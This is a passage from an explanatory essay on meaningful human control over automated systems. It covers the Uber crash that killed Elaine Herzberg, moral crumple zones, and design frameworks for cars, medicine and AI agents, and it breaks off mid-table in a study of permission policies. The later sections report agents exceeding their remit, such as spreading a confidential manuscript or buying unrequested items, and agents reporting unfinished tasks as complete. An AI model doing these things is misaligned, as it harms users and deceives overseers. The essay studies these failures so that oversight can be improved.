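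Veluwenkamp sees a further problem. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they belong to particular people. I have a reason of this kind to visit a woman because she is *my* mother. Other reasons are agent-neutral. If the reason to visit her is only that it would make somebody happy, then anyone who could visit her has it too. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the driver, the engineer and the legislator all have the same moral reason to avoid hitting a cyclist, so the fact that a car tracks this reason cannot show which of them is responsible. But some defenders of the account had used tracking for that purpose, saying for instance that drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions.

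Veluwenkamp considers three ways out:

- Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, and so reject a large family of moral theories.
- Return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, and give up the support of the theory of guidance control.
- Stop using tracking to assign responsibility, and leave that entirely to tracing.

He prefers the last. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the relevant facts and normative reasons, whoever has them.

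This gives a more natural verdict on the unlawful attack. The weapon fails to track the reasons against it, and the commander is responsible because the attack traces back to her. The drawback is that a person can now be fully responsible for a system that is not under meaningful human control, although campaigners wanted such control so that someone would be responsible. The proposal is also harder to implement. Engineers can often find out what a user intends, but to build a system that tracks normative reasons, they must settle what counts in favour of what. The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that tracking then turns into machine ethics, the project of building moral judgement into machines.

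### Tracing: one person who understands and will answer

Philosophers call it tracing when someone is responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice, as the driver with epilepsy was. Their usual example is a drunk driver who chose to drink knowing he would drive afterward.

Responsibility for a complex machine may trace back to someone other than its operator. An airline pilot depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he can't repeat before each flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that he has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If it later prevents him from doing so through no fault of his own, responsibility may pass to the people who designed or maintained it. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

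The condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects.

The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the officers will answer for how they use it. The officers accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

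Their own wording makes this conclusion less secure than it looks. The programmers are surely "in a position to understand" that the victims' families might blame them too, so on a loose reading they meet the condition and there is no gap. The gap exists only if the condition is read strictly, as requiring that the person actually see the system's behaviour as hers to answer for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do lean towards the strict reading when they write that a system may be out of control if commanders feel no ownership of its actions.

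The strict reading is better for preventing accidents, because people seldom act on a danger they regard as somebody else's job. But it is a poor guide to blame, because an engineer could escape blame by never considering whether the danger was their responsibility.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government and does not assign blame.

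| Seconds before impact | The software's classification of Herzberg | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Car travels at 44 mph; operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Car drives on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Car drives on |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Car drives on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
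| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software suppresses braking for one second and gives no alarm; operator looks up during this second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Operator turns the wheel; car travels at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

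The engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. If it was too late, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have softened the blow. A rough calculation shows what was at stake. When the delay began, the car was moving at about 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Under constant braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software could apply, its speed at impact would have been

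√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph instead of 39. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the true figure would have been higher.

The car did not track the most important reason, that a person was crossing, but it did respond to another human reason, the engineers' wish to avoid false alarms. The crash shows why the definition needs the word "relevant", since a system can track some human reasons without being under meaningful human control.

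Tracing looks different for each of the people involved.

**The operator** had completed three weeks of training, which included motorised dummies simulating jaywalkers, and had covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She knew that intervening was her job, so on paper she came closest to meeting both parts of the condition. But her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. The operator could do almost nothing in the final second, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to play the show, much as the drunk driver's traces back to his drinking. She may not have understood her own part of the system. The NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect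 of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine that rarely requires intervention.

**The engineers** were in a position to know that the software did not account for jaywalkers and held back the car's brakes. Operators reported that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber's software also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Volvo's braking system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The engineers therefore seem to meet the first part of the tracing condition. On the second part, they resemble the programmers in the weapons example, because they designed the car on the assumption that the operator would handle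 emergencies.

Uber's managers had reduced the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, which let the company run more cars. The division had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Cameras filmed the operators, and although supervisors seldom checked the recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The managers could have understood both the danger and their own responsibility for it, because they had video evidence of operators using phones.

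Arizona's officials had allowed the tests on public roads. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, investigators asked whether the state's oversight committee or its transport and public safety departments had sought information to monitor the companies' safety. These bodies had collected none. So the officials did not understand what the cars could do, though nothing suggests they couldn't have asked.

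On the loose reading, the managers satisfied tracing, and others probably did too. The system would then have met one of the two conditions for meaningful human control on the night it killed someone. On the strict reading, it is hard to find one person who understood how the software and the operator could fail together and who saw preventing that failure as their responsibility. The strict reading is therefore the one to use when designing a system. Courts and the public can still blame people who had only the means to understand how it could fail.

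### The moral crumple zone

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, the news site Smart Cities Dive reported. They did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with this crash. A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having only limited control over it. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

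Her main example from before self-driving cars is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed a control room that misled them, and the plant's managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

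The description fits Uber's operator less well. The workers at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with false information, whereas she was watching television and could probably have prevented the death. She deserved some of the blame, but she received nearly all of the punishment, even though the company had removed her colleague, left her alone with a dull task that people are known to do badly, and hardly checked on her.

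So naming a responsible person isn't enough. A firm can always put someone in the driver's seat and make her contractually responsible for whatever the car does. As Kozlovski points out, arbitrarily choosing the safety driver or a software engineer would not satisfy tracing. The responsible person needs the training and mental capacity for the role, and a system that makes it technically possible to act. Where these are missing, a rule requiring a named person will produce crumple zones.

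### When the reasons do not favour one option

Even a well-informed person may be unable to answer for a machine's choice if the reasons did not determine it. Kozlovski develops this difficulty with the case of Herbert, who makes a company's hiring decisions. After interviews, he offers a job to Abigail and turns down April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible for discrimination. The panel could mean that he deserves blame (accountability), that he must explain the decision (answerability), or that the decision expresses his own values (attributability).

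Now suppose that Herbert rejects April because accredited software recommended rejecting her. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to think it is not, and it shows him no reasons for its recommendation. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not directly responsible in any of the three senses, because he did not know that he was discriminating, he can't explain the recommendation, and the prejudice is not his. A common proposal for restoring tracing is to make the software provide explanations for its recommendations.

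Explanations have a limit that better software will not remove. Suppose engineers have eliminated the bias. Abigail has more experience, April has more original ideas, and nobody can say that either is the better candidate. It doesn't follow that they are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

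It causes trouble for tracking because software that picks Abigail responds to good reasons, but would have done so too if it had picked April. Veluwenkamp's normative reasons do not help, since they are the reasons that fail to settle the choice. Kozlovski also doubts that the scale from proximal to distal reasons can help, because it seems to need a common unit of measurement, which these reasons lack. This objection may be unfair, since the scale orders reasons by how close they are to an action, not by how much they weigh. Even then, the scale would not help choose between the two, because Abigail's experience and April's ideas are equally close to the decision.

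Tracing is also weakened. If Herbert asks why the software chose Abigail, her experience is a true answer. It makes her a good choice but doesn't show why she should be preferred to April. Herbert can check that the software used no disgraceful reason, which may be enough to settle whether anyone deserves blame, but he still can't properly explain to April why Abigail was chosen over her.

Kozlovski outlines several remedies and leaves their development to future research:

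- The software could detect such cases and pass them to a person. If they are common, it will be much less useful.
- Designers could choose one acceptable definition of "best candidate" in advance and apply it throughout, a method known as precisification.
- Someone could commit to one of the options. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that by doing so, a person creates a new reason in its favour.
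- Designers could look for a form of meaningful human control that does not centre on reasons. Kozlovski thinks this might work for tracing in some systems, but hardly for tracking.

The first and third remedies belong together because people make Chang's commitments when they decide who they want to be, and a hiring program makes no such decision. A company might commit itself to original ideas over experience, for example, and Herbert could explain that to Abigail. Precisification is easier to automate, but whoever picks the definition should then justify it to the rejected candidates. The worst arrangement is probably the most convenient one, in which the software scores Abigail at 0.81 and April at 0.79. Herbert would see a winner and have no way of knowing that he still had a choice to make.

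## From principle to design: cars, medicine and AI agents

An engineer chose whether Herbert's screen shows him a winner or a close call. Tracking and tracing describe what a system should achieve, but engineers still have to work out what to build. Much of the research on this comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where van den Hoven works.

### Four properties to design for

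Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, derive four properties from tracking and tracing. Their group of thirteen includes engineers, designers and philosophers, among them van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp. They apply the properties to two imagined systems. One is a car that can drive a whole trip by itself, but the driver has to stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds. The other is hiring software that scores applicants' video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. Its makers trained it on interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. Applicants who score above a threshold go on to the next round, but neither applicants nor the employer learn how the software produced the scores.

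Designers must first state where the system may operate, and then keep it there. Carmakers already specify an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and traffic that a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral part, which covers what the system ought to do. A designer might use geofencing, which confines automated driving to a mapped area, and choose that area by considering who walks there as well as how good the lane markings are. Moral limits are harder to enforce than technical ones, because people disagree about them and can't state them in numbers. People must therefore be able to decide when the system should leave its domain, and to judge an AI system unacceptable in some contexts.

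The second property is that people and software have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other. A crash becomes likely if the driver thinks the car is steering while the software treats the driver as in control. A designer has to decide how much the car should represent, which might be only a pedestrian's position and path, or also the pedestrian's age and apparent intentions. In hiring, everyone involved needs the same idea of what "teamwork" or "creativity" means for the job. Software trained on old evaluations has learned what managers used to reward, and an employer who hopes to hire different kinds of people may want something else.

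The third property concerns what people can do about the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human–machine systems:

*ability* ≥ *authority* ≥ *responsibility*

People should not have authority over something they can't control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. A car must therefore sound its alarm early enough for the driver to respond. A driver who hears it at the last moment, as Uber's operator did in Tempe, still has the authority to brake but can no longer use it. The same rule applies to a manager who has the final say on hiring but approves the software's list without assessing any of the candidates.

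Finally, designers must link what the system does to decisions by people who know they are responsible. Someone who makes a morally significant decision must be aware of her responsibility at the time, and anyone who later investigates a harm must be able to find the decisions that led to it. An employer could meet the second requirement by recording who set the passing score, when and why. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that requiring this link may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but it would have made it harder for Uber's engineers and managers to assume that someone else was responsible for braking.

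They consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough has to be decided case by case. They arrived at the properties through reasoning and discussion, and no one has yet measured whether systems with these properties cause less harm.

In their method, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mostly assume that tasks will be delegated to AI. They allow for rejecting AI in some contexts in a single sentence, and elsewhere point to an existing technique for dividing tasks between people and machines, but they apply neither to their examples. They list applicants' control over how they present themselves as a relevant moral reason, which could count against scoring faces at all, and then discuss how to explain the scores.

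### Sending the moral decisions to a person

Another Delft group divides the work by the kind of decision. Rotterdam's fire department already uses remote-controlled robots in buildings too dangerous for firefighters. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) consider how such robots could do more by themselves. They want people to make all the moral decisions and the robot to make the rest. One moral decision is whether to keep firefighters out of a building when this means that victims cannot be rescued.

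For this to work, the robot has to recognise moral decisions. It might use the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse to do so. It would then pass the decision to the operator, explain the situation and carry on with its other tasks. The operator could also take over any of those tasks.

In this design the robot is the first to judge which situations are morally sensitive, and it can misjudge them. Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose counting how often the operator corrects it. Suppose a simulated mission contains 20 morally sensitive situations. The robot recognises 16 and hands them over. Of the four it keeps, the operator notices three and takes over (hits) but overlooks one (a miss). A person has then decided 19 of the 20, but the operator caught only three-quarters of the robot's errors. In a building that confused the robot more often, it would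 make many more of these decisions without a person. The evaluation method came out of a focus group with five experts and is still a proposal.

Unlike the four properties, this design gives a general rule for what to delegate, which excludes all moral decisions. Its weakness is that the machine has to apply the rule meant to restrict it, and has to do so during a fire.

### Calvert's layers

Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) covers the people further from the machine and what happens over time. The framework places the machine and its user at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. The next layer contains the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the machine's surroundings. The outermost layer contains governments, regulators and the wider public. Whoever applies the framework works out what each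 of these can change, and through whom.

Calvert distinguishes two ways control can improve after a system goes into use. In distal updating, somebody further away deliberately changes the software, the training or the rules. In proximal updating, the user or the machine learns from experience. Under Calvert's scheme, the Uber operators' reports of jaywalkers should have gone to the engineers and led to a distal update, such as software that accounts for people crossing anywhere.

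Calvert also adds redundancy to the theory of MHC, meaning a second safeguard in case the first fails. Uber had removed two such safeguards, the second crew member and Volvo's own emergency braking.

The framework's treatment of learning is doubtful. Calvert counts a machine's learning during use among the things that can strengthen control, assuming the machine will come to respond better to human reasons. Matthias saw the same learning as the source of the responsibility gap, and the UN's draft text on weapons would stop a system from significantly changing its own mission through such learning. A machine that learns from experience may get better at its task while its users understand it less, so learning would increase control only if somebody checked what the machine had learned.

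Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to build into the framework than tracing, because the relevant reasons differ from one system to the next. The result is mainly a map of who could exert control. The framework centres on the machine from the start, and the steps for applying it do not include deciding whether to automate the task.

### What the medical literature means by control

Calvert illustrates the framework with diagnostic software, and is more specific than most writers on medicine. A physician would approve each diagnosis before treatment, the software would raise an alert when its confidence was low, and the rules would assign ultimate responsibility to the physician, the hospital or the supplier.

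In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) searched five databases for health-related texts that used the phrase "meaningful human control" and had appeared by September 2021. They screened 583 records and a collection of AI ethics guidelines, and kept 42 texts. The technologies over which these texts called for control included diagnostic apps, decision-support software, surgical robots, triage and medical drones. Hille and colleagues sorted 168 passages by the questions they answered.

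| Question | Most frequent answers, with number of mentions |
|---|---|
| What is control for? | Keeping to ethical or legal norms (23); assigning responsibility (22) |
| Who makes it possible? | Designers (19); legislators (6); researchers (4) |
| Who exercises it? | Clinicians (25); patients (5); designers (4) |
| How? | By exercising control directly (29); by monitoring (19) |
| When? | Looking ahead (12); continuously (8); in hindsight (3) |
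| Who checks that it exists? | Government authorities (2) |

The numbers are small because most passages addressed none of these questions. Of the 168 passages, 124 gave no purpose for control and 146 did not say when people should exercise it. Two-thirds of the texts covered the subject in only one or two paragraphs, and eight mentioned tracking or tracing. In 2021, a hospital looking for instructions would have found little beyond the advice that clinicians should be in control. The review cannot show whether later work is better.

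The last row is the most worrying, because if hardly anyone says who should check for control, a hospital can claim to have it with little risk of being contradicted. Some texts did include a standard that an outsider could test. The standard in one text on apps that diagnose Covid-19 was that a person, ideally a health professional, should be able to analyse the factors behind a decision, and override it or refer it to a specialist.

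Hille and colleagues warn of a "labelling gap", in which the label "meaningful human control" takes the place of an argument that using the system is right. A hospital might give its doctors the time, training and power to overrule a program that ranks patients for the last bed in intensive care. That would not settle whether a program should rank them. Hille and colleagues separate the question of whether people control a system from the question of whether using it is right more clearly than most of the literature they reviewed, but they do not offer a way to answer the second question.

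### How much a surgical robot may do

Surgery has a more exact vocabulary. Calvert summarises six levels of autonomy that Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues set out in a 2019 article on surgical robots.

| Level | The robot's part | The surgeon's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's movements | Performs the operation |
| 1 | Constrains or corrects the surgeon's movements | Performs the operation with this help |
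| 2 | Carries out particular tasks | Assigns the tasks and supervises |
| 3 | Works out strategies for a task | Chooses a strategy and supervises |
| 4 | Performs a whole procedure | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs a whole procedure | None |

According to Calvert, surgical robots usually work at the bottom of this scale, where the surgeon directs every movement and can override the machine immediately. Higher up, the surgeon's control depends less on her hands and more on her knowledge. At level 3 she can choose only among the strategies the robot presents, much like the tank crew with its list of objects. Like Roff and Moyes on weapons, Ficuciello and colleagues do not count merely confirming the robot's actions as meaningful control.

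They also think patients may need to know about the surgeon's powers to override the robot before they consent to an operation. A surgeon accused of causing harm could defend herself by showing that she had carefully carried out her duties of control. This is fair to the surgeon, but it gives hospitals another reason to define those duties narrowly.

The scale shows what a robot could take over, but not what it should. Ficuciello and colleagues come closest to addressing that question when they suggest that in emergencies, surgeons may sometimes have to give up meaningful control for the patient's benefit and let the robot act unconditionally. This argument for delegation treats human control as one good among others.

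### Why approving each action fails for AI agents

A surgeon supervising a robot watches one operation at a time, but the AI agent that sorts the research head's mail handles many items an hour. If it handles forty and she spends a minute approving each, she has only twenty minutes of the hour left for anything else.

Reading everything would not necessarily protect the research head either, because she could agree to each action without noticing the pattern they form. Baum and colleagues describe a week in which the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar sender or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. The research head cares a great deal about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it. In another example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript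 half a dozen times, always to someone who plausibly needs it, until confidential work has circulated far more widely than she would have allowed.

In terms of the tracking condition, the agent responds well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones. A human secretary would be less likely to make this mistake, because she would have learned what matters in the group by working there, and her employer could check her understanding by talking to her. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this with an AI agent. Someone has to write down beforehand what a colleague would learn over months.

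### An agenda set beforehand

They call the document a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which for the research head might look like this:

- **Purposes.** Keep the correspondence moving and arrange meetings, with deadlines for joint papers ahead of routine administration.
- **Limits on what the agent may do.** It may decline unsolicited requests from the media. It may not send unpublished work outside the group.
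- **Considerations.** Supervising students is a central part of her job, and her collaborators have to be able to trust her with confidential drafts.
- **Conditions for escalation.** The agent must pass a message to her if it is uncertain, if the case is new or the stakes are high, or if it has turned down several students in a week.

The considerations are included because no list of rules could anticipate every case. A permission to decline media requests, for example, works until a long-standing collaborator writes in her capacity as a journalist. To handle her request, the agent needs to know what the rule is for. Baum and colleagues treat the entries as reasons that hold by default but that other reasons can defeat.

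The agent then acts without asking for approval, except where a condition for escalation applies. Several mechanisms are supposed to keep it to the agenda. Training can make it responsive to the reasons, its internal design can block certain tools, and external monitors can stop it or call in the research head. People still intervene during the work, but the agenda specifies in advance when they do so.

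Afterwards she reviews what the agent did, checking single messages and patterns over days or weeks. This is how she would discover the refused students, and perhaps also that she had never written down how much supervision mattered to her. She then revises the agenda, and the cycle repeats. For this to work, the system must represent reasons without reducing them to a list of prohibitions. It must also keep records short enough for her to read, since a million justifications would be useless to her even if they were all correct, and it must apply her changes before the next round.

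Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that some moral reasons are shared by everyone, so tracking them cannot show who is responsible. The research head has a duty to her students because she is their supervisor. Even if confidentiality rests on reasons that everyone shares, it is on this agenda because of her position. The reply works for someone with a well-defined role, and they restrict their account to such cases, leaving aside agents that serve several people at once or negotiate with other agents.

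### Four ways to fail, and who has to answer

Each part of the cycle can go wrong in its own way.

| Failure | How it could happen to the research head | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Her agenda does not distinguish students' requests from routine ones | She must |
| Translation | She makes the distinction, but the system cannot turn it into a form that the agent can use | The provider |
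| Compliance | The agent receives the instruction in usable form and does not follow it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the week's refusals with the agenda | She must, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

A real dispute would be less tidy than the table. When an agent built on a trained network turns students away, it may be hard to tell whether the instruction was too vague or the agent failed to follow it. The provider will favour the first explanation and the research head the second. Baum and colleagues reply that holding one party more responsible does not make the other less so. Both can owe the students a full answer, in which case neither can simply refer them to the other, but this does not decide who has to repair the damage.

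If nobody has failed in any of these ways and harm still occurs, the research head must answer for it under Kiener's strict moral answerability. For Baum and colleagues, Kiener among them, it is enough that she had the opportunity to take precautions when she wrote the agenda. She may be able to justify herself by showing that the agenda was adequate, or she may admit that it fell short and offer an excuse, such as ignorance she could not reasonably have avoided. She may be to blame only if she can do neither.

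One objection is that this makes her responsibility a matter of luck. Two research heads might write the same agenda with the same care, but only one then receives a kind of request that neither had foreseen, and her agent gives away a confidential draft. It seems unfair to call only her agenda inadequate. Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains, but argue that their account moves it from whether the agent happened to act well on one occasion to whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that arose. Both women are answerable for what their agents do, and luck affects only what kind of answer they can give. This protects the unlucky one from undeserved blame. She is still the only one who has to face an angry collaborator, which Baum and colleagues regard as part of taking on a role.

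The other objection is that agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control. An organisation could write an agenda, file reports every month and change nothing. Baum and colleagues don't claim to prevent this, but they argue that their requirements make the pretence easier to recognise, because an agenda without reasons or an inspection that omits patterns visibly falls short. The research head also remains answerable however complete her paperwork is. But someone has to examine the records to recognise the pretence, and a student whose request was declined sees one polite refusal and can't know about the others. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the people affected need a recognised right to challenge the agent's conduct and the means to do so, which their scheme cannot supply.

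They do address whether to delegate in one respect. They conclude that an agent for high-risk work should not be used until it can be held to an agenda. They suspect that current agents fall short, citing tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. Like the Red Cross's ban on unpredictable weapons, this argument applies only where control is lacking, so it gives no reason to keep a task from an agent that follows its agenda perfectly. They leave the research head to decide whether a machine should be the one to turn down a student.

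### Delegating only what someone can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, starts with the task, which it describes by eleven characteristics. These include how serious a failure would be, whether the result is reversible, how much private information the task involves and how easy the outcome is to verify. Sending an email, for instance, is irreversible, unlike drafting one.

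Their firmest rule is that one should delegate a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. Otherwise, one should divide the task into smaller parts until each can be checked. "Deal with my mail" fails this test, whereas "find three free hours next week" passes because anyone can compare the answer with the calendar. Some parts, such as deciding which student needs help most, will remain matters of judgement however finely one divides them, and the proposal allows for assigning these to people.

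When agents pass work on to other agents, the person who gave the original instruction may be unable to follow what happens. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and obtain new authority from a human. The first option makes sense only if a person or company is responsible for the agent, since an agent cannot itself owe anyone an apology or compensation.

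They also worry about moral crumple zones and about people who approve whatever an agent puts in front of them. They propose making approval deliberately harder in uncertain or critical cases, for example by requiring a written justification, and letting routine tasks through. To keep people's skills from fading, the system might occasionally give them tasks a machine could do.

Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks from most of this procedure, because the checks would take more effort than the tasks justify. Each refusal to a student is such a task, so the exemption would need to account for the combined effect of many small actions, as the research head's weekly inspection does.

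Of the proposals for agents, this one gives the most attention to whether a task is suitable for delegation. Its main tests are practical ones, namely whether someone can check the result, reverse it and find the resources to supervise the task. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that what AI should do differs from what it can do, but they leave the question of what it should do largely to professions and institutions, which would set limits according to the field and the sensitivity of the task.

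### One operator and her coding agents

Ferris and Bonilla (2026) give an example of such a division of work in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*. They studied a woman without formal training in software engineering who used AI agents to build a platform that supports note-taking, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. She could not have written the software herself, and she could not realistically control it by reading the code line by line. They interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

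She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan before work began. One agent wrote the code, and a second reviewed it without having seen the first agent's conversation. She then tried the result on a private test version. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the agents had no access to live data. She also approved the lessons from past mistakes that went into the rulebook the agent read at the start of each session. She exercised most of her control where the agents' work would become permanent or affect other people.

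This served her well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The clearest failures concerned things she could know about only through other software:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running and raised no alarm.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 100 checks were due, 10 never ran and the other 90 passed, it would have shown 100 per cent.
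- A monitor mistook long-running but legitimate work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

In Baum and colleagues' terms, these are failures of inspection. She did look, but what she looked at was misleading. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She and her agents began recreating known faults to see whether the tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside security standards and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items, which they call a sign of broad coverage and not proof of security.

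It is a single case without a comparison, and the operator helped create the process she described. Her reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. Even so, the incidents are specific and show that a person can keep every important decision and still decide on bad evidence.

Ferris and Bonilla examine how she divided the work after she chose to rely on agents. They do not assess whether the platform complied with US health-privacy law or whether someone who could not read its code should have been running it.

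## Whether people who oversee a machine correct its errors

The woman who built the healthcare platform checked her agents' work carefully, but some of the reports she relied on were misleading. Oversight can fail for other reasons too. To correct a machine's error, a person must be paying attention, have time to react, know enough to see that the output is wrong, and have the power to change it. Uber's operator was not paying attention, and the operators at Three Mile Island lacked knowledge. How often people fail in these ways matters because lawmakers now rely on human oversight as a safeguard. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires it for high-risk systems.

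### Attention and time

Tesla requires drivers who use its Autopilot to stay fully attentive and be ready to take over at any moment. Experiments suggest that after an alert, a driver needs 8 to 15 seconds on average to understand the traffic around her. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 250 to 470 metres in that time. She can grab the wheel sooner, but she will be steering without knowing what is beside or behind her. Uber's software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, so even an immediate alarm would have given a distracted driver less time than the experiments suggest drivers need. Drivers can take over safely when the car predicts the handover well in advance, for example before a motorway exit, but they are a poor backup against sudden danger.

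Users who approve an AI agent's actions run out of attention, even though the agent usually waits as long as they need to answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests to act. That figure by itself is little evidence of inattention, since most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. But users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work, which suggests that they read plans more critically than single commands.

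Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. A program that automatically screens commands blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that the program missed, so adding their review as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

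Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify making automatic screening the default. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects, so real users may do better than 13.6 per cent. These caveats do less to explain the decline over a session.

Many users turn off requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that had access to users' files, and counts 105 in which the user's review, or lack of it, contributed. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through without review, as when users switch on "YOLO mode", which approves everything, to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains, which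 a user who sees only the command cannot check, however carefully they read it.

Experienced users seem to intervene when something looks wrong rather than check every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to the text of the study reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

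This is probably a better use of limited attention, but it only catches errors that look wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, and the study didn't measure what participants would notice in practice.

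### Rules in advance and approval on the spot

Someone tired of approving an agent's actions could instead decide beforehand what it may do, which is the idea behind the normative agenda that Baum and colleagues propose. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a simple version of this idea with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent attempted eighteen actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

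| How permission worked | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants approved or denied every action | 59.6% | 18 |
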